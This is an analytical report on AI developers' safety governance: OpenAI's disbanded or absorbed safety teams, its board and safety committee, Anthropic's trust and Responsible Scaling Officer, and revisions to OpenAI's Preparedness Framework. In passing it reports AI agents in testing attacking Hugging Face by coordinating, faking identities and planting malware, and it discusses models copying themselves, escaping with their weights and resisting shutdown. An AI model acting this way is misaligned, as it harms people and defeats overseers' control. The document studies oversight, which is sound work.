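Brundage was unusually specific about where the work would go. A group doing economic research moved under OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. Fortune (2024) quoted Brundage as saying the other staff would be "distributed among other teams", and Beebom reported that some projects would pass to Mission Alignment, a team then one month old.

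For the economists, this was little more than a change of manager. They still worked on economics alongside colleagues in the same field, and an outsider could ask Chatterji what they were producing. The other team members' work was harder for outsiders to track. One policy researcher, who had worked on tests of dangerous capabilities, left after the team closed and told colleagues that OpenAI no longer seemed to have a place for that kind of work.

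The AGI Readiness team could not delay a release, and nobody had to take its advice. OpenAI gave up a group of employees whose job included telling the company that it was unprepared. Brundage could still say so from outside, and he cited greater freedom to publish as one reason for leaving, but an outsider learns much less about the company's plans.

### Mission Alignment

On 25 September 2024, Altman announced that Joshua Achiam, a safety researcher who had joined OpenAI in 2017, would lead a new team called Mission Alignment. By February 2026, about sixteen months later, OpenAI had closed the team and moved its seven employees elsewhere.

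The name of OpenAI's mission alignment team has led people to disagree about what the team did. In AI research, "alignment" usually means making models behave as people intend, and *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’* (Panda, 2026) described the team as working on this kind of alignment for the company's models. Platformer wrote that the team's purpose was to promote OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits everyone. OpenAI had therefore closed either a second alignment research team, if Panda was right, or something closer to a policy and communications office, if Platformer was.

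The company's own statements mostly support Platformer's account. While Achiam still had the job, OpenAI (2025) published a biography saying that he helped the organisation in "defining and evangelizing the mission". He gave a fuller account in February 2026, in a public conversation posted by OpenAI (2026). He said he had begun in technical safety research but had come to think that many safety questions depend on what risks society will accept. As head of Mission Alignment, he said, he had worked on how AI might affect international security, how charities could make better use of it, and which new kinds of risk existing safety frameworks might not cover.

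OpenAI had an Alignment team, separate from Mission Alignment, that researched how to make models behave as intended. An OpenAI job advertisement, *Researcher, Alignment*, describes the Alignment team as working to keep AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". Reporters who described Mission Alignment in similar words had probably confused the two teams.

By his own account, part of Achiam's work on Mission Alignment was looking for risks that nobody else was assigned to study. The team was therefore not a publicity team, though it did not do alignment research in the usual sense. Some of the other six members may have spent their time differently from Achiam.

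Panda reported that OpenAI called the closure a routine reorganisation. Achiam took some of the work with him into his new post as chief futurist. In *Introducing Our Chief Futurist*, he explained that he and a colleague, the physicist Jason Pruet, would study how AI might change the world and publish their findings. One early result was a paper on international security, a subject he had already worked on at Mission Alignment. Achiam had left OpenAI by mid-August, about six months after taking the post.

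By then, the projects that Mission Alignment was due to inherit from AGI Readiness had lost two host teams in under two years. Either move could fairly be called absorption. But each new manager has their own priorities, and a project can disappear without being formally cancelled because nobody has been told to finish it.

### Preparedness

Preparedness is a more serious case because the team assessed models that OpenAI was about to release. OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* announced the team in October 2023 and assigned it to address persuasion aimed at individuals, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and models that could copy themselves and adapt without human help. The team would test models for these dangers, and write and maintain the policy that became the Preparedness Framework.

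It also had to look for dangers not on the list. To find some, OpenAI ran a public competition and awarded each of the ten best entries $25,000 in credit for using its models. Hundreds of people entered. The winning ideas included causing plane crashes by interfering with radio frequencies and tampering with patients' medication doses.

Aleksander Mądry was the first head of OpenAI's Preparedness team. In December 2023, he told a US Senate forum that his team was driving the company's work on catastrophic risk (*Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*). OpenAI moved him to other research in 2024, and at least one other person held the post before the company hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026. Scandinaro ran the team for about five months.

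In July 2026 OpenAI placed its safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. The chief research officer, Mark Chen, announced the change in a memo to staff, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), which cites Wired. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain would fill in while the company looked for a successor. By Stan's count, this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

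The merger was a reconstitution. The safety teams kept their work but had a new executive above them.

The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July, and that senior staff in separate teams had taken over subjects such as biological and cyber risk. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* repeated the company's explanation that it was streamlining before going public, and called the changes "staff cuts", but The Next Web found no sign that anyone had lost a job. Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI but moved to studying what might happen if AI systems began to improve themselves.

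OpenAI rejected the main claim. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web and ETV Bharat (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). The company said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, who all reported to Jain, but it did not name them. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

In both accounts, OpenAI divided the work by subject and gave each subject to a senior person. OpenAI could call this "streamlining" without contradicting its denial if it meant redistributing responsibilities within a team that still existed.

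The two sides dispute whether this was disbandment, which depends on whether Preparedness still had its own head, staff and remit. Its head had moved to other work, and OpenAI mentioned no replacement in its statement. Jain was in charge of Preparedness only as part of overseeing all three subjects. The single remit had been split into several, and it was unclear whether the testers still worked together full time or had joined other teams and taken on other duties.

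A team can survive losing its head. The safety systems department also lost its head in July and continued under Jain. A vacancy is temporary if the company means to fill it, so the definition also needs to consider who is the most junior person responsible for everything the team used to do. In June 2026 that was Scandinaro. In August, according to OpenAI, it was Jain, whose job was much broader. By this test, OpenAI absorbed the team but kept its name, unless it had appointed a new head of Preparedness, with a staff and a budget, without announcing it.

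Observers also disagreed about the departures. OpenAI's ethics lead, Chloé Bakalar, left at about the same time as Heidecke and Achiam, and Engadget reported concern that the company was neglecting safety in favour of growth. According to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026), the exits were seen as an overdue removal of underperformers. The chief revenue officer was also leaving, which makes it less likely that OpenAI singled out safety staff, but within a few months it still had to replace three people who had worked on safety and ethics.

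The assessments continued, and in early August OpenAI slowed work on Astra because the model was skilled at cyberattacks. This is some evidence that assessments under the new arrangement could still produce unwelcome findings, although the old team may have done much of the testing.

### Closures at Microsoft and Meta

Two other large companies closed teams of this kind in 2023. In March, during a round of 10,000 job cuts, Microsoft laid off what remained of its ethics and society team, which had helped product designers apply the company's AI principles. It kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets the company's rules on AI. In November, Meta broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of its members to generative AI work.

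Meta absorbed its safety team, while Microsoft disbanded its team without absorbing the staff. Microsoft kept its central office and cut the people who worked most closely with its products, which is the opposite of what companies usually say they are doing when they break up a safety team.

### Separate teams or safety staff everywhere

Developers that disband or absorb a safety team usually argue that safety work should take place throughout the company. Axios reported in 2024 that Google and Meta had both argued this after their own reorganisations. It also reported critics' reply that a dedicated team was the best way to secure resources and a say in decisions.

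Safety staff who work beside the engineers learn about training plans early. A biologist on the research team may hear in March that a model is about to be trained on laboratory protocols, and can suggest leaving some of them out, while a biologist on a separate, central team may not find out until June, when the finished model arrives for testing and any change is expensive. The Next Web also raised the problem that warnings sent to central teams can be filed and forgotten.

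The danger is that the biologist now works for someone with a launch date, who would have to delay their own product to give the tests three more weeks. But OpenAI's record gives little reason to think that a separate team solves this. Preparedness was a separate team when OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, yet staff had only nine days to test the model's safety before the release, according to Fortune's sources. Safety testers need some control over the schedule, which having their own department does not give them.

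OpenAI's risk leads report to a head of safety rather than to product managers, which gives them real but limited protection. Since the July merger, the safety teams have come under an executive who is also responsible for research, so she can settle disagreements between safety and research before anyone more senior hears about them. This may be quicker and usually better than sending every dispute to the chief executive, but it also means that a serious objection might never reach him.

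A separate safety team can make a shortage of resources easier to see, even if it does not prevent one. OpenAI's Superalignment team had a co-founder in charge and a public promise of compute, but by most accounts it still lacked resources, and its standing as a team could not make up for the loss of Sutskever's influence. Because the team was separate, its members knew what they had requested and what they had received, and several of them or their colleagues could tell a reporter. Had OpenAI spread the same 25 people across ten teams, each team might have noticed a refused request or two, but nobody would have known the total.

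Dividing the work by subject creates a different problem, because some dangers fit no subject or several. In the Hugging Face attack, AI agents coordinated with one another, faked identities and planted malware. The cybersecurity lead is responsible for malware, but it is less clear who should have been studying whether agents in separate tests could coordinate. The original Preparedness team was instructed to look for dangers not on its list, and Achiam did something similar at Mission Alignment. A head of safety could assign someone to look for such dangers, but that work is easy to postpone because no release depends on it and nobody can predict what it will find.

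The case for spreading safety staff across other teams is stronger for research than for assessment. Goldman reported that some of the most effective ways of controlling today's models came from researchers who were worried about much more powerful ones. Leike helped invent the training method, based on human feedback, that made chatbots practical. Working closely with product teams would help such ideas reach users sooner. But a manager who had to justify every project by the next release might never have funded them, so some researchers still need their own budget.

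Assessment is different because it is meant to determine whether the company should go ahead. Assessors should not judge their own work, or work that their manager has promised to deliver by a deadline. This holds even though one reason for separating a clinical trial's monitoring committee from the people running the trial, preventing results from leaking, does not apply to an AI developer.

A company could get most of both advantages by seating its assessors with the engineers, having someone outside research decide the assessors' pay and promotion, and letting the assessors decide when a test is finished. OpenAI's three risk leads may have some of these protections. In its August statement, OpenAI gave only the name of their boss and did not say whether a lead who disagreed with Jain could take the matter to the Safety Advisory Group.

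## How committees are reconstituted with new members or powers

Changes to a committee's members or powers are harder for outsiders to judge than the closure of a safety team, because the committee keeps its name and continues to meet. The changes may make it more or less independent of management. To tell which, outsiders need to know who sits on the committee, who appointed them and what they can decide.

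### OpenAI's board in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Altman and Greg Brockman held two of the six seats, so the decision needed the votes of all four other directors. These were Ilya Sutskever; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. The board had not replaced three other directors who left earlier that year, and four votes would not have been a majority on a board of nine.

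Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and to any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to accept unless the board brought Altman back and resigned. Many of them were about to sell shares in a sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Late on 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board of three. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, would chair it. The other members would be the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers and D'Angelo, the only one of the four who kept his seat.

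OpenAI's new directors joined the board knowing what had happened to their predecessors. They were like new members of a clinical trial's monitoring committee that had recommended stopping the trial, only for three of its four members to be gone within five days and the trial to continue. A regulator would have good reason to distrust the result of such a trial.

The comparison fails in other respects. A monitoring committee only advises, whereas OpenAI's directors were the highest authority in the organisation and chose and removed one another. Nobody outside the board, including investors and employees, had a vote on its membership. On paper, few overseers in the AI industry were safer from dismissal. They gave up their seats without being dismissed, because they would otherwise have been governing a company with almost no staff.

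The board had not ruled on a model either. The new directors hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal, and in March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of its findings but not the full report. According to the summary, the old board had acted within its authority, but Altman's conduct had not required his removal, and the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Toner complicated this account in a podcast interview that May, when she said Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so directors could not judge how well these were working. If she was right, the closer parallel is a monitoring committee that discovers its sponsor has been sending it unreliable data. Even if such a committee has no opinion about the drug, it can't do its job until somebody corrects the data.

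OpenAI's new board was less independent of the chief executive because most of the directors who had tried to remove him had left, and he rejoined the board himself in March 2024. It is harder to show that the new directors were individually less independent, since neither Taylor nor Summers had worked for the company.

### The Safety and Security Committee since May 2024

OpenAI's board set up its Safety and Security Committee two months after Altman rejoined the board and eleven days after it became public that the company had closed its Superalignment team. Taylor chaired the committee, and the other directors on it were D'Angelo, Altman and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer who had joined the board in March. The other five members were senior employees, including the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness and security. Counting Altman, six of the nine members were therefore judging their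 own work or that of close colleagues.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had 90 days to review the company's safety processes and recommend improvements to the full board. At that stage, it had no power over any particular release. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the US National Security Agency, joined the committee in June. Zico Kolter joined on 8 August, when OpenAI (2024) said that he would bring "expertise in AI safety and alignment" to its governance. The committee's job was still to make recommendations, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon’s Kolter Joins OpenAI Board of Directors, Safety and Security Committee*.

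The largest change to OpenAI's safety committee came in September 2024. Peters reported in The Verge that the committee ended its 90-day review by recommending that it become an independent "Board oversight committee". Altman and the other employees left, Kolter became chair, and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman stayed. According to Fortune (2024), the committee had previously only made recommendations, but it would now supervise the safety evaluations of new models and could delay a launch until OpenAI had dealt with its concerns.

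This did more for the committee's independence than any other change in its history, because everyone who worked for the company left the committee just as it gained a power worth influencing. However, the committee shared this power to delay launches with the full board, where Altman still had a seat. OpenAI did not specify in its announcement who would prevail if four members wanted to hold back a model and the rest of the board wanted to release it.

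In October 2025, OpenAI's commercial arm became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit above it became the OpenAI Foundation. The committee stayed with the Foundation, and Kolter stayed on the Foundation's board but did not join the company's. An agreement with California's attorney general gave him "full observation rights", which Fortune explained as the right to attend every meeting of the company's board and see the information the board receives about AI safety decisions. Kolter said that the committee would keep its existing authorities.

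This made Kolter modestly more independent. He no longer had to vote on the company's budget or answer for its growth, which brought him closer to the position of a trial monitor, who should have no other role in the trial. But the other three committee members sat on both boards. If the company's directors discussed moving a launch a month earlier, Kolter could listen but not vote against it. If he then raised the matter in his own committee, three of its four members might already have supported the earlier date as company directors.

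Paul Christiano's appointment in September 2026 reduced the overlap between the committee and the company's board. The OpenAI Foundation gave him a seat on its own board and on the committee, and made him, like Kolter, a non-voting observer on the company's board. If the other three members stayed, company directors' share of the committee fell from three-quarters to three-fifths, which was still a majority.

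Christiano brought experience that few directors have, having led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and evaluated advanced models for the US government. He kept his government post as a senior technical adviser but had to recuse himself in that role from all model evaluations and anything related to OpenAI, so the government lost some of his expertise.

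| Date | Members | Powers | Reports to |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Taylor (chair), D'Angelo, Seligman, Altman and five other employees | Review safety processes and recommend changes | The nonprofit's full board, including Altman |
| September 2024 | Kolter (chair), D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman | Supervise safety evaluations; delay launches, together with the full board | The same board |
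| October 2025 | Kolter (chair) and three members who also sit on the company's board | As before, according to Kolter | The Foundation's board, which controls the company |
| September 2026 | Christiano joins; he and Kolter only observe the company's board | Oversight of safety and security across the Foundation and the company | The Foundation's board |

The last column has changed less than the others. The committee has always answered to the nonprofit's board. Taylor chairs both that board and the company's, so he would preside on both sides if the nonprofit and the company disagreed over a release.

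### The trustees above Anthropic's board

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tried to establish independence at a higher level through its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, with no economic value but the right to elect directors. It is meant to have five members with no financial interest in the company. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an account by the company's outside lawyers on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the number of directors the trustees elect was to rise gradually.

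The trustees choose most of Anthropic's directors, who supervise the managers who decide whether a model is safe to release. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, and *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic's share prospectus rules out any role for the trustees in daily management or setting strategy. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, called the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The nearest equivalent in a clinical trial would be an independent panel that picked most of the drug company's board. Few sponsors have such a panel, and it would not replace a committee that reviews the trial's results.

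The trust does have some involvement in individual decisions. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) examined the company's certificate of incorporation and found that Anthropic must notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The trustees could then ask their directors to oppose the action. The trustees also advise the company's leaders on major decisions.

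The existing trustees have the main say in choosing new ones. When Anthropic described the trust in 2023, it said that trustees would serve one-year terms and elect their successors. In a later announcement, it said that trustees select new members "in consultation with Anthropic". That might mean that Anthropic is consulted only as a formality, or that it has something close to a veto. The trust agreement would settle the question, but it was still unpublished in early October 2026. Later that month, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, still described the trust's terms as undisclosed.

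One-year terms make a removal rule less important than it would be elsewhere, because trustees who fall out with a colleague can decline to re-elect that person. Short terms protect a trustee from the company only as long as the other trustees are also willing to resist it.

Of the five trustees whom Anthropic named in 2023, only Neil Buddy Shah, the head of a global health organisation, remained by October 2026. Christiano, another of the original five, left in April 2024 for a job in government. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists Shah's colleagues as Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve; and Stubbs. The fifth seat was empty. There is no public sign that Anthropic forced anyone out.

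Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court, left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Trial monitors are not supposed to have continuing financial ties to the sponsor, because someone who hopes for more from the company may hesitate to displease it. The same concern applies to trustees who might later work for Anthropic. The prospect of a job may never have affected Cuéllar's judgement as a trustee, but the other trustees have now seen that such a job is possible. A ban on owning shares does not remove that incentive, but a waiting period of a year or two between leaving the trust and joining the company would weaken it considerably.

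### How an empty seat changed the majority

In April 2026, the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to the board. The trustees had now chosen four of the seven directors, which brought the trust's power over the board to its intended level. This made the board more independent of management and investors, because those four directors could outvote the other three on anything.

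The trust-elected majority lasted a few weeks. Jay Kreps, another director elected by the trust, resigned in May, and the trustees had not replaced him when loops wrote on 7 October. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders: Dario Amodei, the chief executive, his sister Daniela, the company's president, and Yasmin Razavi. Under the certificate, the chief executive breaks ties, so the shareholder-elected directors would have won if the board had split along these lines, even though the trust still had the right to fill four of the seven seats.

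OpenAI's vacancies in 2023 had the opposite effect and helped four directors outvote the chief executive's side. Neither change of majority required amending a rule. The trustees could have restored their majority at any time by making an appointment, but two of their own five seats were empty until Stubbs joined.

### What Anthropic's listing documents changed

Anthropic filed its public prospectus on 26 October 2026 and sold shares to the public in November. In *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, the company told investors that the trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" the directors who make up the board's majority. The power to remove matters because directors who gradually come to side with management risk losing their seats.

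The listing changed who chooses the other directors. Previously, investors holding one type of preferred share elected Razavi. Anthropic has now issued a single Class F share to a company owned by its seven co-founders. That share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of every director the trust does not choose, and selling more ordinary shares does not dilute its voting power. Together, the trustees and the founders can fill the whole board, so investors cannot elect a director unless the founders agree.

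Shareholders also had a way to bypass the trust. In 2023, the company's lawyers wrote that a large enough majority of stockholders could amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent. Fortune (2026) reported in June on a paper that favored Anthropic's structure over OpenAI's and identified investors' power to terminate the arrangement as the key difference. Loops found no such power in the certificate of incorporation and concluded that it must be in the unpublished trust agreement.

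A rule that lets investors overrule or abolish a company's trustees could also protect those trustees, and OpenAI's crisis in 2023 suggests why. OpenAI's investors and staff had no formal means of overruling the board, so they used threats, which worked in under five days. If a rule states how large a majority is needed to overrule the trustees, the trustees know how far they can go, and investors are less likely to revolt because they have a formal alternative. The weakness of this argument is that the required majority needs to be public. Otherwise outsiders cannot tell whether the trustees are secure or could easily be abolished.

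The prospectus seems to have moved that power closer to management. On thezvi's reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust after the listing. Employees other than the founders hold another new class of stock, Class E, which votes only on special matters and gives each of them votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. If thezvi is right, outside investors can no longer get rid of the trust, but the founders and employees, whose work it is meant to check, can if enough of them agree.

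The founders' share will lapse once most of them have left. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will then divide into three groups serving three-year terms, with one group up for election each year. That would make it hard to vote out most of the directors at once. It would not have protected OpenAI's board in 2023, because that board left without a vote.

Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Loops inferred that the trust had chosen Liddell too, in which case the founders chose neither member. The committee is Anthropic's closest equivalent to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, but unlike OpenAI's in its first months, it has no executives. The committee that nominates directors is less independent. Stock exchange rules allow Anthropic to include non-independent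 directors on it because the trust controls most board seats, and the company has used this exemption to seat Daniela Amodei.

### The Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, also gives powers to a single employee. In the October 2024 version, the Responsible Scaling Officer proposes updates to the policy, checks that the company follows it and receives staff reports of possible breaches. The officer and the chief executive together decide whether a model's test results and safeguards are good enough for the company to proceed. They share that decision with the board and the trust before acting on it, but the policy does not require either body's approval.

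Two co-founders held the post in its first two years. Sam McCandlish was the first, and Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, succeeded him in October 2024. The policy lists the officer's duties but sets no fixed term or procedure for appointment and dismissal, so the officer presumably serves for as long as the company's leaders wish. One of the few safeguards is that a report of a breach involving the officer's own conduct should go to one or more directors instead.

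Replacing McCandlish with Kaplan did little to increase or reduce the post's independence. As chief science officer, Kaplan led much of the research that the policy was meant to restrain, and since the listing he has shared control of the Class F share with McCandlish and the other founders. That makes him hard for a colleague to bully, and he may be better placed than a junior official to win an argument with Amodei. But he is also judging work for which he is partly responsible. His role is comparable to that of the medical monitor in a clinical trial, the sponsor's own doctor who follows patients' safety day by day. The medical monitor is distinct from the independent committee, and a trial that needs a committee has both.

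### Who can remove an overseer, and who hears why

Trial sponsors can replace their monitors too, but under the FDA's draft they should follow a procedure already in the charter and tell the agency why.

Members of OpenAI's committee have weaker protection. A board that creates a committee can ordinarily change its members by a vote, and Altman was one of the directors with a vote when the Foundation took its present form. OpenAI's commitments to two state attorneys general restrict some changes to its governance, but they do not give committee members fixed appointments. The formal step for removing Kolter as chair would be the same whether he had missed meetings or delayed a popular model.

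At Anthropic, the trustees, who are outside management, can remove the directors they elected. This gives those directors better protection from a displeased chief executive than members of OpenAI's committee have. The Responsible Scaling Officer has the least protection, apart from any that comes with being a founder.

Anthropic's listing added a safeguard that resembles the FDA's. Under US securities rules, a listed company has four business days to report that a director has left. If the director resigned over a disagreement about how the company operates, and its executives know this, the company must describe the disagreement and publish any letter the director wrote about it. Narasimhan or Liddell could therefore make a dispute over safety public by resigning. If a director is voted out without any stated cause, however, the company has to report only the date. The rule covers directors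 and certain senior executives but not trustees, so a trustee who resigned in protest would have to explain why to the public without the company's help.

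## Changes to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

A company can also change what its safety bodies do without replacing anyone, by changing the rules they apply. OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* on 18 December 2023 and replaced it with Version 2 on 15 April 2025. Version 2 seems to have still been in effect in late 2026.

The 2025 revision of the Preparedness Framework included tightenings, loosenings and clarifications. A tightening makes OpenAI take more precautions or take them sooner, a loosening does the reverse, and a clarification states existing duties more exactly without changing them. Broadly, OpenAI improved its rules on how to protect a dangerous model but loosened those on which dangers the framework covers and who checks OpenAI's work.

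### Which dangers count

Under the beta, OpenAI tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and model autonomy, which covered a model's ability to act, spread and improve without human help. Under version 2, it tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A new second tier, "Research Categories", covers dangers that OpenAI plans to study but has not given a threshold for holding back a release.

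OpenAI now applies five tests when deciding which dangers to track. A danger must be plausible, measurable, severe and impossible without advanced AI, and its harm must be either immediate or beyond remedy. Publishing these tests clarified how OpenAI decides, so outsiders can now argue that it has misapplied one.

OpenAI defines "severe" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The beta had the same dollar threshold but specified only "many individuals", so the new definition may exclude some disasters that the old one covered. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI's document for legal compliance, has a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, so a cyberattack that killed 200 people would be large enough only for that document.

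Removing persuasion loosened the framework and drew the most attention. Under the beta, a model reached the High level if it was as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", which OpenAI thought could dramatically affect elections. It reached Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) moved persuasion to other policies, including investigations of misuse and limits on using the company's products for political campaigning. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, such as laws on labelling AI-generated content.

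Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported the change in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, under a headline that OpenAI no longer saw mass manipulation as a critical risk. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi found the company's argument "entirely unpersuasive". He agreed that much of the problem needed a response from society but denied that this excused OpenAI, and cited the beta's description of the Critical level.

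OpenAI's argument works fairly well for ordinary propaganda and spam, which the beta rated Medium, but it is weak for the higher levels. A model that could persuade almost anyone to do anything might well cause severe harm by OpenAI's own definition, and investigating misuse would not reveal such a model before its release. The beta's persuasion category included tests for deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information), and both now appear within the Research Categories.

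Manipulation is also one of the four risks in the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The framework defines tiers of severity for the other three but not for manipulation, and OpenAI still favours monitoring after release over testing beforehand. OpenAI seems to have brought manipulation back into its documents because of the law, but it has not yet restored a threshold.

OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to the Research Categories, arguing that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. This too loosened the framework, but the company's reason is better here, because a threshold that its staff could not test would have protected nobody.

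### Where the thresholds lie

The beta graded every danger as Low, Medium, High or Critical. Version 2 keeps only High and Critical, because the lower levels "were not operationally involved" in the work. That explanation is nearly right, since the beta let OpenAI release only models that scored below High. Dropping the labels was mostly a clarification, but outsiders lost an early warning, because a move from Low to Medium would have shown them that a model was getting closer to a restriction.

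The new wording of the thresholds matters more than their number.

| Threshold | December 2023 | April 2025 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological, High | Helps people with basic training make a known weapon, or an expert devise a new one | Helps people with basic training make a known weapon, compared with the tools of 2021 | Mixed |
| Biological, Critical | Helps an expert devise a highly dangerous new weapon, helps anyone at all make a known one, or automates the whole process | The first and last of these | Looser |
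| Cyber, High | Finds valuable flaws in hardened targets unaided, or carries out a detailed attack plan | Automates attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, or finds and exploits flaws of practical use | Probably tighter |
| Cyber, Critical | Exploits flaws of every severity "across all software projects", or invents and executes new kinds of attack | Exploits flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems; second route unchanged | Tighter |
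| Autonomy or self-improvement, Critical | Survives and copies itself in the wild, escapes with its own weights, or does AI research unaided | Does AI research at a superhuman level, or makes progress five times faster for several months | Looser |

The 2021 baseline for biological weapons is a useful protection because small increases in help from one model to the next add up when each model is measured against the same starting point. If OpenAI instead compared each new model with the chatbots already available, each might seem to add only a little help, and no model would ever cross the threshold.

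The change to the Critical threshold for cyberattacks mattered in 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September that Astra had reached the threshold. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance, which matches the 2025 wording. Under the beta, OpenAI could have argued that Astra did not meet the "all software projects" test by pointing to some software it could not break, although Astra might still have met the threshold by its other route.

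For self-improvement, OpenAI moved the threshold the other way. In the beta, one example of Critical autonomy was a model that discovered and confirmed, by itself, a way to double the efficiency of computing. Under version 2, a model can reach Critical by enabling OpenAI to make a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. If "several" means three, OpenAI would make about fifteen months of progress at the 2024 pace before the model met the test. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator. A model can also reach Critical by being a "superhuman research-scientist agent". This test should give earlier warning, but the framework does not explain how to recognise such an agent.

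OpenAI now lists a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown as a Research Category. It said its account of how this ability would lead to severe harm was not yet mature enough. The beta version of the framework would have required OpenAI to treat such a model as Critical. If such a model appeared now, OpenAI plans to make the ability a tracked category, so it would write the threshold after the ability had appeared.

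### Safeguards before release and during training

Under the beta, OpenAI tested each model with and without its safeguards, and could release it only if the safeguarded version scored Medium or below. Version 2 rightly calls this method "flawed". Suppose a model can explain how to make a dangerous pathogen, but its developers have trained it to refuse. Tested with its safeguards on, it would refuse every question and score as though it lacked the ability, but a user who later found a way around the refusals could still get the instructions. The test also would not measure safeguards outside the model, such as banning suspicious accounts.

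OpenAI must now list the ways a release could lead to severe harm, choose safeguards against each, and decide how to measure whether each safeguard works well enough. It puts the results in a Safeguards Report. The Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

The new method is better, but its pass mark is vaguer. One team might require that expert testers fail to defeat a safeguard in 1,000 hours while another accepts 50, and both could claim to have followed the framework. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog ailabwatch, praised the new structure as more sensible but objected that OpenAI had not said how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked. It concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI's change log presents the new method as a clarification, but the method tightens the framework by requiring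 more analysis and loosens it by removing the fixed score.

OpenAI tightened its rules on misalignment, the risk that a model does something harmful that nobody asked for. The beta had one sentence about it, which applied only to Critical models. Under version 2, a model that reaches High in cybersecurity needs safeguards against misalignment before OpenAI can use it on a large scale inside the company. Ailabwatch thought this was much better than the beta but found the proposed safeguards inadequate. The rule does not clearly cover models that are still being tested, as the models that attacked Hugging Face were.

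Both versions restrict further training of models that reach Critical. Under the beta, OpenAI had to have sufficient safeguards in place by the time a model reached that level, although it could continue work that made the model safer. Version 2 also requires adequate safeguards during development, but under its table of thresholds OpenAI has to halt only until it has "specified" them, and building safeguards can take much longer than specifying them. The document as a whole should be read as requiring both, so the wording in the table is probably careless drafting rather than a deliberate loosening.

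A larger gap is that version 2 never defines the Critical standard, as its appendices describe safeguards and security only for High models. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework again before any model reached Critical, but it linked to the April 2025 version when it rated Astra Critical. Its staff therefore had to work out what a Critical model needed when they already had one.

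### If a rival releases a dangerous model

Version 2 includes an exception that the beta did not have. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may "adjust" the safeguards it requires against that danger. The conditions make it plain that this means lowering them. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the release has happened, and may then make the change only if:

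- it judges that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it acknowledges the change publicly;
- it keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

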